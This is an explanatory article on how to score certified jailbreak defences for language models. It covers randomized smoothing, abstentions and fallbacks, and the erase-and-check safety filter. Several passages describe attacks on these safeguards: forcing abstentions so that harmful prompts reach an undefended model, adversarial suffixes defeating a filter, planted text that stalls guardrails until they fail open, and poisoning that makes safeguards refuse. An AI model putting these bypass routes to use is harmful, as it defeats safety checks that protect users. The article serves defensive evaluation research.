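PREDICT draws a single sample and compares the two most common labels. It returns the more common one if the gap between them is larger than a fair coin would plausibly produce, and abstains otherwise. The chance that it returns any label other than the smoothed classifier's true prediction is at most α. PREDICT doesn't first guess the top label from a separate sample, so it uses a two-sided test, which allows for either label being ahead by luck. With two labels and 100 copies, the leading label needs 67 votes instead of the 66 that a one-sided test would require.

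With more than two labels, PREDICT can return a label for an input on which CERTIFY abstains. Suppose the most common label gets 450 of 1,000 votes and the second most common gets 200. PREDICT returns the most common label because the gap is wide, but CERTIFY would abstain on an input like this because that label has less than half of the votes.

Cohen and colleagues measured how often PREDICT abstained on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the accuracy they would have reported if they had excluded abstentions.

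| Copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 70% |

Drawing more copies raised the share of correct answers from 65% to 69%. Excluding abstentions would have made accuracy appear to fall from 74% to 70%, and the setting with the fewest copies would have looked best, because PREDICT mostly abstained on pictures that the smoothed classifier gets wrong anyway.

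A developer who certifies a defence with 100,000 copies per input and then deploys it with 100 should report both results. The certificates apply to the full vote, but users get the results from the smaller sample, including its abstentions.

### How an attacker can force an abstention

These abstention rates come from ordinary images. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker could make PREDICT abstain much more often while staying inside the certified radius. The certificate guarantees only that the winning label keeps more than half of the full vote. If an attacker reduces that share to just over half, the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same, but a small sample can no longer show which label is ahead.

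Suppose a label has 90% of the full vote, which gives a radius of 1.28σ. In the worst case, a change of size 1.2σ reduces its share to about 53%. The certificate still holds, but PREDICT with 100 copies would abstain more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 copies it would nearly always answer, but the attacker could make it abstain again by moving closer to the edge of the radius.

Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning label keeps a clear lead. If the label in this example had to keep at least 75% of the vote, PREDICT with 100 copies would still answer at least 97% of the time, but the radius would shrink from 1.28σ to 0.61σ.

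The harm from a forced abstention depends on what the system does next. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, point out that an attacker can deliberately trigger abstentions to overload an expensive fallback, such as human review. They tampered with a model's training and targeted certifiers that don't rely on sampling, so their experiments don't measure how easily an attacker could force PREDICT to abstain. The fallback could matter even more in a jailbreak defence. If the system passes every undecided prompt to the undefended model, an attacker who can force an abstention can bypass the defence without breaking a certificate.

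## Why must an input be both correct and certified to count?

To score CERTIFY's results, researchers choose a radius r and count an input only if its label is correct and its certified radius is at least r.

Cohen and colleagues define the score as an average over the whole test set. Let m be the number of inputs, xᵢ the i-th input, cᵢ its right label and g the smoothed classifier. Then

zᵢ = 1 if g(xᵢ + δ) = cᵢ for every change δ smaller than r, and 0 otherwise

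certified accuracy at radius r = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ) ÷ m

This formula requires an input to be both correct and certified. "Every change" includes no change, so the original input must be labelled correctly. That label must also stay the same throughout the radius, because any other label would be wrong. An input that fails either condition adds nothing to the sum but still counts towards m.

Researchers can only estimate this score from CERTIFY's results. An input that earns no credit in those results may still have z = 1, but nobody has proved that it does.

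In *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) express the same idea in terms of error. An input counts as an error if at least one allowed change leads to a wrong label. They let the allowed size of change differ between inputs because they want a theoretical limit on error for unseen data. A benchmark, however, needs a single radius for all inputs. If each prompt only had to survive changes up to its own certified radius, a prompt that fails after two replaced words would count as much as one that survives ten, and the score would be no stricter than ordinary accuracy.

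The formula also assumes that the right label stays the same for every change smaller than r. This assumption is safe for faint changes to a photograph but less safe for prompts. Replacing "process" with "neighbour" in "How do I kill this process?" turns a harmless question into one the system should refuse. The system could then earn credit for a certified "answer" label that also covers the harmful question.

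### A stable label can be a wrong label

In the earlier example of a six-word harmful request, thirteen of the fifteen copies voted "refuse" and two voted "answer", which gave a certified radius of one word. Now suppose thirteen vote "answer" and two vote "refuse". Replacing one word still affects only five copies, so the worst case is still 8–7, and the certificate is just as valid. It now proves that the system will comply with the harmful request whichever single word the attacker replaces.

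The attacker has no reason to replace any word, because the original request already works. If a developer counted certificates without checking the labels, this prompt would raise the defence's score.

A model can be robust on an input and still be wrong about it, because the standard definition of robustness doesn't mention the right answer. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, call a model robust on an input if its prediction stays the same on every slightly altered version of that input. Checking whether the prediction is right requires a label from outside the model, so the check is only as reliable as the labelling. If a test set wrongly lists a harmless question as harmful, a system that answers it properly loses credit, even if its prediction is certified.

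Stable mistakes are common. In the ImageNet test of PREDICT described earlier, 30% of the labels were wrong even with 10,000 copies per picture. Cohen and colleagues also compared each label with the smoothed classifier's top label over 100,000 copies, and the share that differed rounded to zero. So nearly all the errors came from pictures where a wrong label clearly won the vote. A rule that only withheld credit from undecided votes would have given these errors credit.

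ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so mistakes are easier there than in a choice between "refuse" and "answer". Cohen and colleagues also don't report how many of the wrong labels had a large certified radius. Still, their result shows that drawing more copies makes the outcome of the vote more certain without making the winning label more likely to be correct.

### Where the definition came from

Lecuyer and colleagues built PixelDP, a defence for image classifiers that adds random noise inside a neural network and averages the output over many runs. They proved its guarantee with mathematics from differential privacy, a method for hiding individual records in a database. Cohen and colleagues later treated PixelDP as the first version of randomized smoothing with a proof.

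The PixelDP paper defines certified accuracy as the fraction of the test set on which predictions are "both correct and certified robust for a given prediction robustness threshold". The threshold is the radius r. Lecuyer and colleagues described the measure as already standard for certified defences, citing three other papers from 2018 by Wong and Kolter; Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang; and Dvijotham and colleagues.

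They also reported "precision on certified examples", the share of certified predictions that are correct. This measure is useful when an application can hand uncertified predictions to a person, because its developer needs to know how often the certified ones are right. If the application has to classify every input, the developer needs to know what share of all inputs will still get the right label under attack.

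Precision on certified predictions can be much higher than certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold of 0.05, PixelDP certified a little over 60% of the pictures, and 93.9% of those certified predictions were correct. Multiplying the two gives a certified accuracy of about 57%. Lecuyer and colleagues published both figures, so readers could work this out. A developer who quoted only the 93.9% would leave out the nearly 40% of test pictures that PixelDP did not certify.

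Cohen and colleagues kept the requirement that an input be both correct and certified, and applied it to a procedure that can abstain, giving no credit for abstentions. Later papers mostly copied this definition. For example, *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) repeats it almost word for word.

### One thousand prompts and four scores

Suppose a smoothed jailbreak defence is tested on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The right output is "refuse" for the harmful ones and "answer" for the harmless ones. In this table, a label is "certified" if its certified radius is at least r, say three words, and uncertified if the radius is smaller.

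| Result | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and certified | 300 refused | 250 answered | 550 |
| Right but uncertified | 60 refused | 90 answered | 150 |
| Wrong but certified | 20 answered | 40 refused | 60 |
| Wrong and uncertified | 20 answered | 20 refused | 40 |
| Abstained | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A developer could truthfully report any of these four scores:

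| Score | Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count | 550 ÷ 1,000 | 55% | Share of all prompts that provably keep the right label under every change up to r |
| Abstentions left out | 550 ÷ 800 | 68.75% | The same share, but only among prompts on which the system reached a decision |
| Certificates only | 610 ÷ 1,000 | 61% | Share of all prompts that provably keep their label, whether it is right or wrong |
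| Precision | 550 ÷ 610 | 90.2% | Share of certified labels that are right |

Only the strict count gives a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack. The certificates guarantee that 550 prompts keep the right label whatever an attacker does within the radius, but they don't guarantee the right label for any of the other 450. If an attacker could prevent a correct label on all 450, accuracy would be 55%, and the other three scores would be too high.

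Leaving out the abstentions also lets the developer raise the score by abstaining more. Suppose the developer reclassifies the system's 190 uncertified labels as abstentions. The denominator falls from 800 to 610, and the score rises from 68.75% to 90.2%, although no certificate has changed. The strict count stays at 55%, because uncertified labels and abstentions both score zero.

The certificates-only score includes 60 prompts that the system provably gets wrong. An attacker can send any of the 20 harmful ones as written and get through. A harmless user whose prompt is among the 40 certified refusals can't get it accepted by changing up to three words. These prompts are worth reporting because they show developers which errors a small change in wording won't fix, but they shouldn't count as successes. A filter that labelled every prompt "harmless" would score 100% on this measure, since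 its label never changes.

Precision is not a lower bound under attack, even though 550 of the 610 certified prompts are certain to keep the right label. Those prompts had certificates before the attack, but a deployed system receives the altered prompts and has to certify them afresh. An attacker can move a correctly handled prompt towards the edge of its radius, where the label is still right but the remaining radius is too small to count. If attackers did this to 300 of the 550 prompts, the system would have 310 certified labels left, 250 of them right, and its precision would fall to 81%. Precision also doesn't measure how many prompts a defence certifies, so a defence that certified ten prompts out of 1,000 and got all ten right would score 100%.

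The strict count is an average, so it depends on the mix of prompts. This defence scores 60% on the harmful prompts and 50% on the harmless ones. With 900 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, its expected score would be 59%. A developer should therefore publish both scores, which also tell readers more about the risk. The full vote is already "answer" on 40 of the 500 harmful prompts. An attacker who stays within three words can change it from "refuse" to "answer" on at most 160 more, so the smoothed classifier lets through at most 200.

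### What the strict count costs on ImageNet

Counting only inputs that are both correct and certified can make a good classifier look much worse. This table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the noise level that did best at each radius. Standard accuracy is the score at radius zero. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many of the correct predictions were also certified at that radius.

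| Radius | Noise σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Correct predictions with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 73% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 65% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 19% | 43% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 27% |

The row for radius 2.0 corrects an apparent slip in the paper's summary table, which pairs the 19% with σ = 0.5 and a standard accuracy of 57%. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, CERTIFY can't return a radius above about 1.9, and the paper's fuller table lists the 19% under σ = 1.0.

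The certificate requirement removes 18 percentage points at radius 0.5 and 32 at radius 3.0, where only 12% of the photographs still count. A change of size 3.0 still looks small. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture, it would shift each colour value by about two steps out of 255.

The rows describe more than one classifier. The classifier that certifies 12% at radius 3.0 certifies 38% at radius 0.5, where another classifier certifies 49%. That other classifier certifies nothing at radius 1.0 or beyond, because its noise level limits the radius it can certify. A developer who tuned the noise separately for each radius and presented the best results as one defence would be claiming a classifier that doesn't exist. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by listing the noise level in every row.

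Some of the loss in accuracy comes from the noise and would remain under any way of counting. PixelDP's results show the two losses separately. An undefended network got 77.5% on ImageNet. Adding PixelDP reduced this to 68.3%, and requiring a certificate for changes of up to 0.09 reduced it again, to 59%. Both drops are about nine points, but only the first affects users, because the second consists of correct predictions that Lecuyer and colleagues could not certify.

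### Is the strict count too pessimistic?

An input without a certificate may still be robust, so the strict count can understate a defence's robustness. In the 1,000-prompt example, the system is wrong on 100 prompts. The other 900 could all keep the right label under every allowed change, if the full vote were also right and secure on every abstention. The smoothed classifier's real score under the worst attack therefore lies between 55% and 90%.

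Cohen and colleagues prove that the certified radius for a single input can fall short of the true robust radius by any amount. They construct a base classifier that returns label A everywhere except in a narrow band, where it returns label B. The input sits in the middle of the band. If 46% of the noisy copies land inside the band, A wins the vote with 54%, which gives a certified radius of 0.1σ. Moving the input in either direction takes it away from the middle of the band, so A's share of the vote rises to about 70% at a distance of σ and about 92% at 2σ. No change of any size can make A lose, but the certificate only covers changes smaller than 0.1σ.

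This example supports the objection, but it also shows why the input isn't counted. With a different base classifier, which has a single straight boundary between A and B, an input can get the same 54% and the same certified radius of 0.1σ, but a change just beyond that radius does switch the label. CERTIFY gets identical votes in the two cases, so crediting the first input because of its votes would mean wrongly crediting the second as well.

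A better proof can certify some of these inputs without changing the classifier or its votes. If a label has 80% of the full vote and its only rival has 20%, the formula that Lecuyer and colleagues used gives a radius of about 0.24σ, and the one that Cohen and colleagues proved gives 0.84σ. When Cohen and colleagues applied the older formula to their own ImageNet classifier, its certified accuracy was lower than with the new one. Every input that only the new formula certified was already robust, but it did not count under the older formula.

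A developer can raise certified accuracy by improving the proof, without changing the defence. As with a more accurate judge, researchers should apply the improved proof to every defence they compare, and credit the gain to the proof rather than the defence.

Lecuyer and colleagues attacked a PixelDP network that had a certified accuracy of 59% for changes up to 0.09. Against changes of size 0.5, over five times as large, it still got more than 60% of pictures right, while an undefended network fell to 11%. They had adapted the attack to PixelDP by averaging over 20 noise draws at each step, because noise can hide a weakness from an attacker without removing it.

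The real robustness at size 0.5 could still be well below 60%, since a stronger attack might do better. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst one, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. Publishing both for the same radius shows readers how much remains unknown. Replacing the lower bound with the upper one because it looks more realistic would bring back the problem that certificates were meant to solve. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested show how far accuracy under attack can fall.

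The objection is most convincing when researchers use the strict count to rank defences of different kinds. Lecuyer and colleagues compared PixelDP with a CIFAR-10 model that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial images. The Madry model came with no certificates, so its certified accuracy would be 0% at any radius above zero. Yet it did about as well as PixelDP against the changes PixelDP was built to resist, and better against the kind the Madry model was trained on (77% correct versus 69% at one attack size). The 0% would reflect only the lack of a proof, so a fair comparison has to test both models against attacks.

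Loosening the standard of proof is a worse remedy. Bhardwaj and colleagues wanted to avoid running a classifier 100,000 times per picture, so they trained a second network to predict the vote from the picture. This made certification nearly 600 times faster. Their procedure still draws 100 real copies to check the top label, but it then puts the predicted counts into the usual formula for the lower bound as if they were real votes.

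They acknowledge that the predictions can be too high as well as too low. When one is too high, the procedure can return a radius larger than the true one, and the α in the formula no longer limits how often this happens, because the formula assumes that the votes were actually drawn. Their average certified radius was 5–10% below that of the full procedure, which suggests that the network's predictions were conservative overall, but the radius for any single picture could still be too large. The result is a useful estimate of certified accuracy but not a lower bound, even though the paper uses the strict definition.

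## Should an abstention count as a failure, a refusal or nothing?

The strict count gives an abstention no credit, but a deployed system still needs a fallback, a rule for handling prompts on which the vote is undecided. The system can pass such a prompt to the undefended model, refuse it, send it to a human reviewer or return nothing.

In research on language models, "abstention" usually means a refusal. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2025), a survey of the subject, defines it as "the refusal to answer a query" and includes refusals of harmful requests. A smoothed jailbreak defence, however, abstains only when the votes don't settle which label has won. "Refuse" is one of those labels, so a refusal can be a correct and certified prediction.

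### What happens to an undecided prompt

In the 1,000-prompt example, the defence abstained on 100 of the 500 harmful prompts and 100 of the 500 harmless ones. This table shows how different fallbacks would handle these 200 abstentions.

| Fallback | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, or return nothing | 460 of 500 (92%) | 340 of 500 (68%) |
| Pass to a model that answers them all | 360 of 500 (72%) | 440 of 500 (88%) |
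| Send to a reviewer who is always right | 460 of 500 (92%) | 440 of 500 (88%) |

A developer could refuse undecided prompts when testing safety, let them through when testing usefulness, and report 92% for safety and 88% for usefulness. Neither rule achieves both scores. Achieving both would require a reviewer who judged every undecided prompt correctly, and that person would have to read a fifth of all prompts.

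The 72% figure is correct only if the undefended model answers every prompt. If its own safety training made it refuse 70 of the 100 undecided harmful prompts, the system would block 86%. The developer has to run those prompts through the model to find out how many it refuses.

The better fallback also depends on how common harmful prompts are. Suppose one real prompt in a hundred is harmful. Out of 10,000 prompts, the defence would abstain on 20 harmful ones and 1,980 harmless ones. Refusing them all makes sense only if helping with one harmful request does more damage than 99 needless refusals. That may be true of a request for help with a biological weapon, but probably not of a request for an insulting poem.

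An attack success rate or over-refusal rate should count each abstention as whatever the deployed system would do with that prompt, but a certified score needs a different rule.

### Why certification gives abstentions no credit

If a system refuses every undecided prompt, the 100 undecided harmful prompts count as blocked in an ordinary test. They should not count towards certified accuracy, because nothing proves that the system would still refuse them after an attack. An undecided vote may be close to a tie, so changing one word could give "answer" a clear lead.

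The developer could earn this credit by changing the voting rule. If eight of the fifteen copies of the earlier six-word request vote "refuse" and seven vote "answer", a majority rule gives no certificate, because replacing one word affects five copies and could raise the "answer" votes to twelve. If the system instead answers only when at least thirteen copies vote "answer", it will provably refuse the request whichever single word the attacker replaces.

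This protection puts harmless users at a disadvantage. Even a harmless request with all fifteen votes for "answer" could fall to ten after one word is replaced, so the system could no longer certify any answer at a radius of one word. Counting abstentions as certified refusals under the original majority rule would credit the system with the benefit of the stricter rule without this disadvantage.

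### Coverage and selective error

Selective classification is the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for trading errors against rejections. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that Chow's model assigns a penalty to wrong predictions and another to abstentions, and that the classifier should abstain when the expected penalty for predicting is higher than the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty for a mistake is ten times the penalty for requesting a human review, the classifier should request a review whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%.

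*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that this rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A jailbreak defence could similarly require more confidence to answer than to refuse.

The costs are also hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of choosing costs for an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver. They prefer to report two quantities, coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system makes a prediction. When every mistake counts equally, selective risk is simply an error rate:

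selective error = wrong predictions ÷ all predictions made

In the 1,000-prompt example, coverage is 80% and the selective error is 100 out of 800, or 12.5%. If the developer reclassified the 190 uncertified labels as abstentions, the selective error would fall to 9.8%, but coverage would fall to 61%. Publishing both figures lets readers see when a developer has improved a score by abstaining more. Geifman and El-Yaniv plot the error at every level of coverage.

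They also built a procedure that lets the user choose a maximum error rate. It searches a labelled sample for a confidence threshold that keeps the true error below that rate, with at most a 0.1% chance of failure. Their CIFAR-10 classifier labelled about 93.5% of pictures correctly when it had to label every one. With a target error of 1%, it labelled 78.6% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong.

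The results for language-model guardrails, which screen prompts or responses, are much less favourable. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains separate models to estimate whether a guardrail's decision is right, then keeps the decisions most likely to be correct. For Qwen3Guard, it could keep about 36% of decisions at an error rate of 10%, and the rest would need a fallback. A variant that worked from heavily compressed versions of the text kept less than 2%. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of decisions it covers.

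Selective error, however low, cannot replace certified accuracy. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the labelled sample, and an attacker chooses inputs that don't.

### Credit for rejecting an attack

Some researchers try to detect altered inputs instead of labelling them correctly, and they count certain abstentions as successes. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts a detector as robust on an input if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a set distance. Rejecting the original counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything gets no credit.

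Under this definition, the 200 abstentions in the 1,000-prompt example still don't count towards the score, because those prompts were unaltered. The 550 prompts with correct, certified labels all count, even if an attacker can make a small-sample vote abstain on altered versions of them. Any of the 150 correct but uncertified prompts also counts if attacks on it can cause only abstentions. The score is therefore between 55% and 70%.

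Tramèr also proves that the option to reject can double the size of change that a system withstands. Suppose a harmful prompt has a certified "refuse" label for changes of up to three words, and an attacker replaces six. If the altered prompt had a certified "answer" label for changes of up to three words, a prompt with only three of the six replacements would be within three words of both prompts. It would then need both labels, which is impossible. The altered prompt must therefore either have the label "refuse" or lack a certificate.

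A developer can use this by refusing every prompt without a three-word certificate. Apart from the small chance of a false certificate, the defence in the example would then block 300 harmful prompts even after any six-word change. It would block 96% of the harmful prompts as written, but answer only 50% of the harmless ones, compared with 68% when it refused only undecided prompts.

The proof works in the other direction too. Given a detector that withstands six-word changes, one can build a classifier that withstands three-word changes:

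1. Run the detector on the altered prompt and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the prompt, search all prompts within three words for one that it accepts, and use that label.

The search always finds something, because the original prompt is within three words. Any prompt it finds is within six words of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label. The search would usually take far too long to run, but the proof shows that a detector's claim is as strong as a classifier's claim at half the distance.

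Tramèr used this result to check 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, and later attacks completely broke many of these detectors. A jailbreak defence whose high score under attack comes mostly from abstentions deserves the same scepticism.

### Can a missing certificate reveal an attack?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates offer less security than people expect. Clean and attacked inputs can both have certificates, so a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already attacked the input, a problem they call "detection without distinction". Even a useless classifier that always gives the same label with 75% of the vote would certify every input.

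They conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a defender can act on. Tramèr's proof doesn't contradict this, because it assumes that the original input had a correct, certified label and that the attacker stayed within a known distance. A deployed system receives only the final prompt, so it can't check either assumption.

Their argument supports recording abstentions, since a count of certificates alone would leave out the information they consider most useful. But a missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack. In the 1,000-prompt example, 390 unaltered prompts have no certificate at three words, so an operator who treated every missing certificate as an attack would raise false alarms on 39% of all prompts.

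Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers search for weak points, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted people. An "undecided" message could create a similar risk, because it would reveal that a prompt was close to changing label. A system that refuses undecided prompts could avoid this by using the same wording for every refusal.

They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, and answer that the word "guarantee" may lead people to neglect other safeguards. This prediction is plausible, but they argue for it without testing it.

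### When a test should forbid abstentions

*Robust Privacy*, which applies smoothing to personal data, records abstentions when it measures certified radii but doesn't allow them when it tests whether smoothing stops an attack. The recorded abstention rates range from 0.03% to 8.12%, depending on the noise and the number of copies.

In that test, an attacker tries to reconstruct faces like those in a recognition model's training data. The attacker repeatedly adjusts an artificial picture and watches how the model's label changes. The protected model must return the majority label every time, however close the vote. Otherwise, the paper argues, the attack might fail just because the model abstained. Under this rule, smoothing cut the attack success rate from 73% to 21% while keeping accuracy at 98.4%. More noise cut it to 4% but lowered accuracy further.

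The rule makes a large difference when the sample is small. Some of these tests used only ten copies per query. At α = 0.01, the level the paper uses for its certificates, all ten copies have to agree to avoid an abstention. A model that could abstain would have done so on every split vote, and much of its apparent protection might have come from those abstentions.

Researchers should use the same rule for jailbreaks if they want to know whether voting itself helps. But refusing is a legitimate way to stop a harmful request, so this test would not measure the safety of a product that refuses undecided prompts. To measure that, they should test the product with its real fallback and use the same fallback when they measure over-refusal.

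### Does giving abstentions no credit reward guessing?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that common scoring rules encourage models to make things up. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, so a model maximises its expected score by never abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The strict count also gives zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, so it might seem to have the same flaw.

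The objection is right about ordinary accuracy. If the defence in the example guessed on its 200 undecided prompts and got 120 right, its accuracy would rise from 70% to 82%. Its certified accuracy would stay at 55%. A label counts towards certified accuracy only if its lower confidence bound is high enough for the chosen radius, and guessing adds no votes to raise that bound.

A developer could weaken the confidence bound so that guessing improves the score. With 100 copies, raising α from 0.001 to 0.05 would reduce the votes needed to avoid an abstention from 66 to 59.

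The confidence bound doesn't prevent a developer from training the classifier to guess. Suppose the developer retrains the base classifier to vote decisively on borderline prompts, even when it has no good reason to prefer either label. All 200 abstentions become certified labels, and half of them are correct among both the harmful and the harmless prompts. This table shows the blocked and answered rates if the system refuses undecided prompts.

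| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 55% | 65% |
| Wrong labels | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful prompts blocked | 92% | 82% |
| Harmless prompts answered | 68% | 78% |

The higher certified accuracy is real, because 100 more prompts now provably keep the right label. But the defence also lets through 50 more harmful prompts, which don't lower its score under the strict count. A developer who cared only about certified accuracy would therefore always take this risk.

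Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers. The test's instructions would state a confidence target t, and each wrong answer would lose t ÷ (1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, then

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the target. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, although the paper mistakenly gives it as 2. If each correct, certified label in the example earned one point and each wrong label lost three, retraining would lower the score from 250 to 50.

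Some evidence suggests that models respond to such incentives. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

A penalty would be harder to set for a jailbreak benchmark, because how much harm an abstention does depends on the fallback. The choice of penalty could also change which defence ranks first. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and the original defence in the example would score −350, below the zero scored by a system that abstained on every prompt. Reporting wrong labels and abstentions next to the strict count avoids this problem, because readers can then apply penalties that suit their own use.

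### Attackers who want an abstention

An attacker can sometimes force an abstention without breaking a certificate. In the 1,000-prompt example, if the system passes undecided prompts to a model that answers them, an attacker may be able to get harmful help on the 300 prompts with certified refusals. If the system refuses undecided prompts, those 300 stay blocked, but an attacker may be able to make it refuse the 250 prompts with certified answers. Neither fallback fully preserves the 55% certified accuracy in deployment.

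An attacker who controls part of someone else's prompt, such as a web page that a user wants summarised, could cause the user's harmless request to be refused. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that attackers can use adversarial prompts or poisoned training data to make a safeguard block legitimate requests.

Lorenz and colleagues, who warned that attackers could overload human reviewers, give a formula for the average cost of handling an input:

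average cost = cost of the model + abstention rate × cost of the fallback

They estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as an automated classifier. If an automated decision takes 1 unit of time and a review takes 1,000, the average time in the example is 201 units per prompt. An attacker who forced an abstention on every prompt would raise the average to 1,001 units and give the reviewers five times as much work. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that a similar attack on an app store that checks for malware could delay software updates.

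Ordinary testing might not reveal this weakness. In one set of experiments, poisoning 1% of the training data cut the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points on pictures containing a hidden trigger, but barely changed it on normal pictures.

A system may also need a fallback when its guardrail takes too long. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes attacks on guardrails for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools and outside data. The attacker plants text in data that the agent retrieves, and this text causes the guardrail to produce extremely long reasoning. In full deployments, delays grew by a factor of up to 148. If the system lets actions through when the guardrail runs out of time or computing power, the attacker can bypass the guardrail without causing it to make a wrong decision. A benchmark should therefore record time-outs as well as undecided votes, and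 apply the deployed fallback to both.

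## What do certificates for language models guarantee?

Researchers developed the strict count for image classifiers, where the size of a change is measured as a distance between pixel values. Text has no equally natural measure. An attacker can add a string of characters, replace a word or rewrite the whole request, and each published certificate for language models covers only some of these changes. "Certified" also means different things in different papers, so a certified score is hard to interpret without knowing which changes it covers and what its proof assumes.

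### Erase-and-check

Many jailbreaks leave the harmful request intact and add text to it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, used this to build a defence called erase-and-check. It screens prompts with a safety filter, which labels a text harmful or harmless. To defend against suffixes of up to d tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
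2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any of these versions, and harmless otherwise.

The proof is short. Suppose the filter flags a harmful request before anyone attacks it, and an attacker then appends a suffix of up to d tokens. At some point, erase-and-check has erased exactly as many tokens as the attacker added, so only the original request remains. The filter flags it, and erase-and-check labels the attacked prompt harmful. This works for any suffix, however the attacker found it. Therefore

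share of attacked harmful prompts caught ≥ share of unattacked harmful prompts that the filter catches

Kumar and colleagues report the right-hand side as their certified accuracy, so they can measure it without running any attacks. They tried two filters. Llama 2, a general-purpose language model instructed to classify prompts, caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, caught all 120 AdvBench prompts held back for testing. With up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 version correctly accepted 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%.

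The certificate fixes a weakness in the DistilBERT filter. When Kumar and colleagues ran the filter on its own, an automated attack made it miss every harmful prompt by adding a suffix of only 12 tokens. Inside erase-and-check, the same filter provably catches all 120 test prompts with any suffix of up to d tokens.

The guarantee for each prompt is a proof, but the 92% and 100% are ordinary test results. The 120 test prompts came from the same collection as the 400 used to train and validate the filter. The filter caught all 120, which gives 95% confidence only that it catches at least 97.5% of prompts from that collection. It could do worse on prompts from elsewhere.

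The Llama 2 filter can also classify the same text differently on different runs, so its guarantee is a probability that applies to each attempt. If it flags a particular request 90% of the time, an attacker who submits ten attacked versions could have up to a 65% chance of getting at least one through. DistilBERT always classifies the same text the same way, so repetition doesn't help the attacker.

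### What the extra checks cost harmless users

Smoothing takes a majority vote, but erase-and-check labels a prompt harmful if the filter flags even one version of it. This is why the certified accuracy stays at 92% or 100% however large d is. It also means a harmless prompt gets through only if the filter accepts every shortened version.

Suppose someone asks "How do I build a bomb shelter". Erasing the last word leaves "How do I build a bomb", which a good filter should flag. Erase-and-check must then refuse the question about the shelter, because "shelter" is one of the suffixes that its certificate covers, and a better filter would not prevent this refusal.

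Kumar and colleagues also extended the method to attackers who insert one block of text anywhere in the prompt or scatter single tokens throughout it. The proof is the same, but the procedure has to erase every possible block or combination of tokens in turn. For a 50-token prompt and d = 20, it checks 21 versions to cover suffixes, 811 to cover single blocks, and more than 100 trillion to cover scattered tokens.

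This table shows how the DistilBERT version performed on 120 harmless prompts.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Most tokens erased | Harmless prompts accepted | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block anywhere | 0 | 100% | 0.02 seconds |
| One block anywhere | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 seconds |
| One block anywhere | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 seconds |
| Scattered | 2 | 100% | 0.32 seconds |
| Scattered | 4 | 100% | 4.59 seconds |
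| Scattered | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 seconds |

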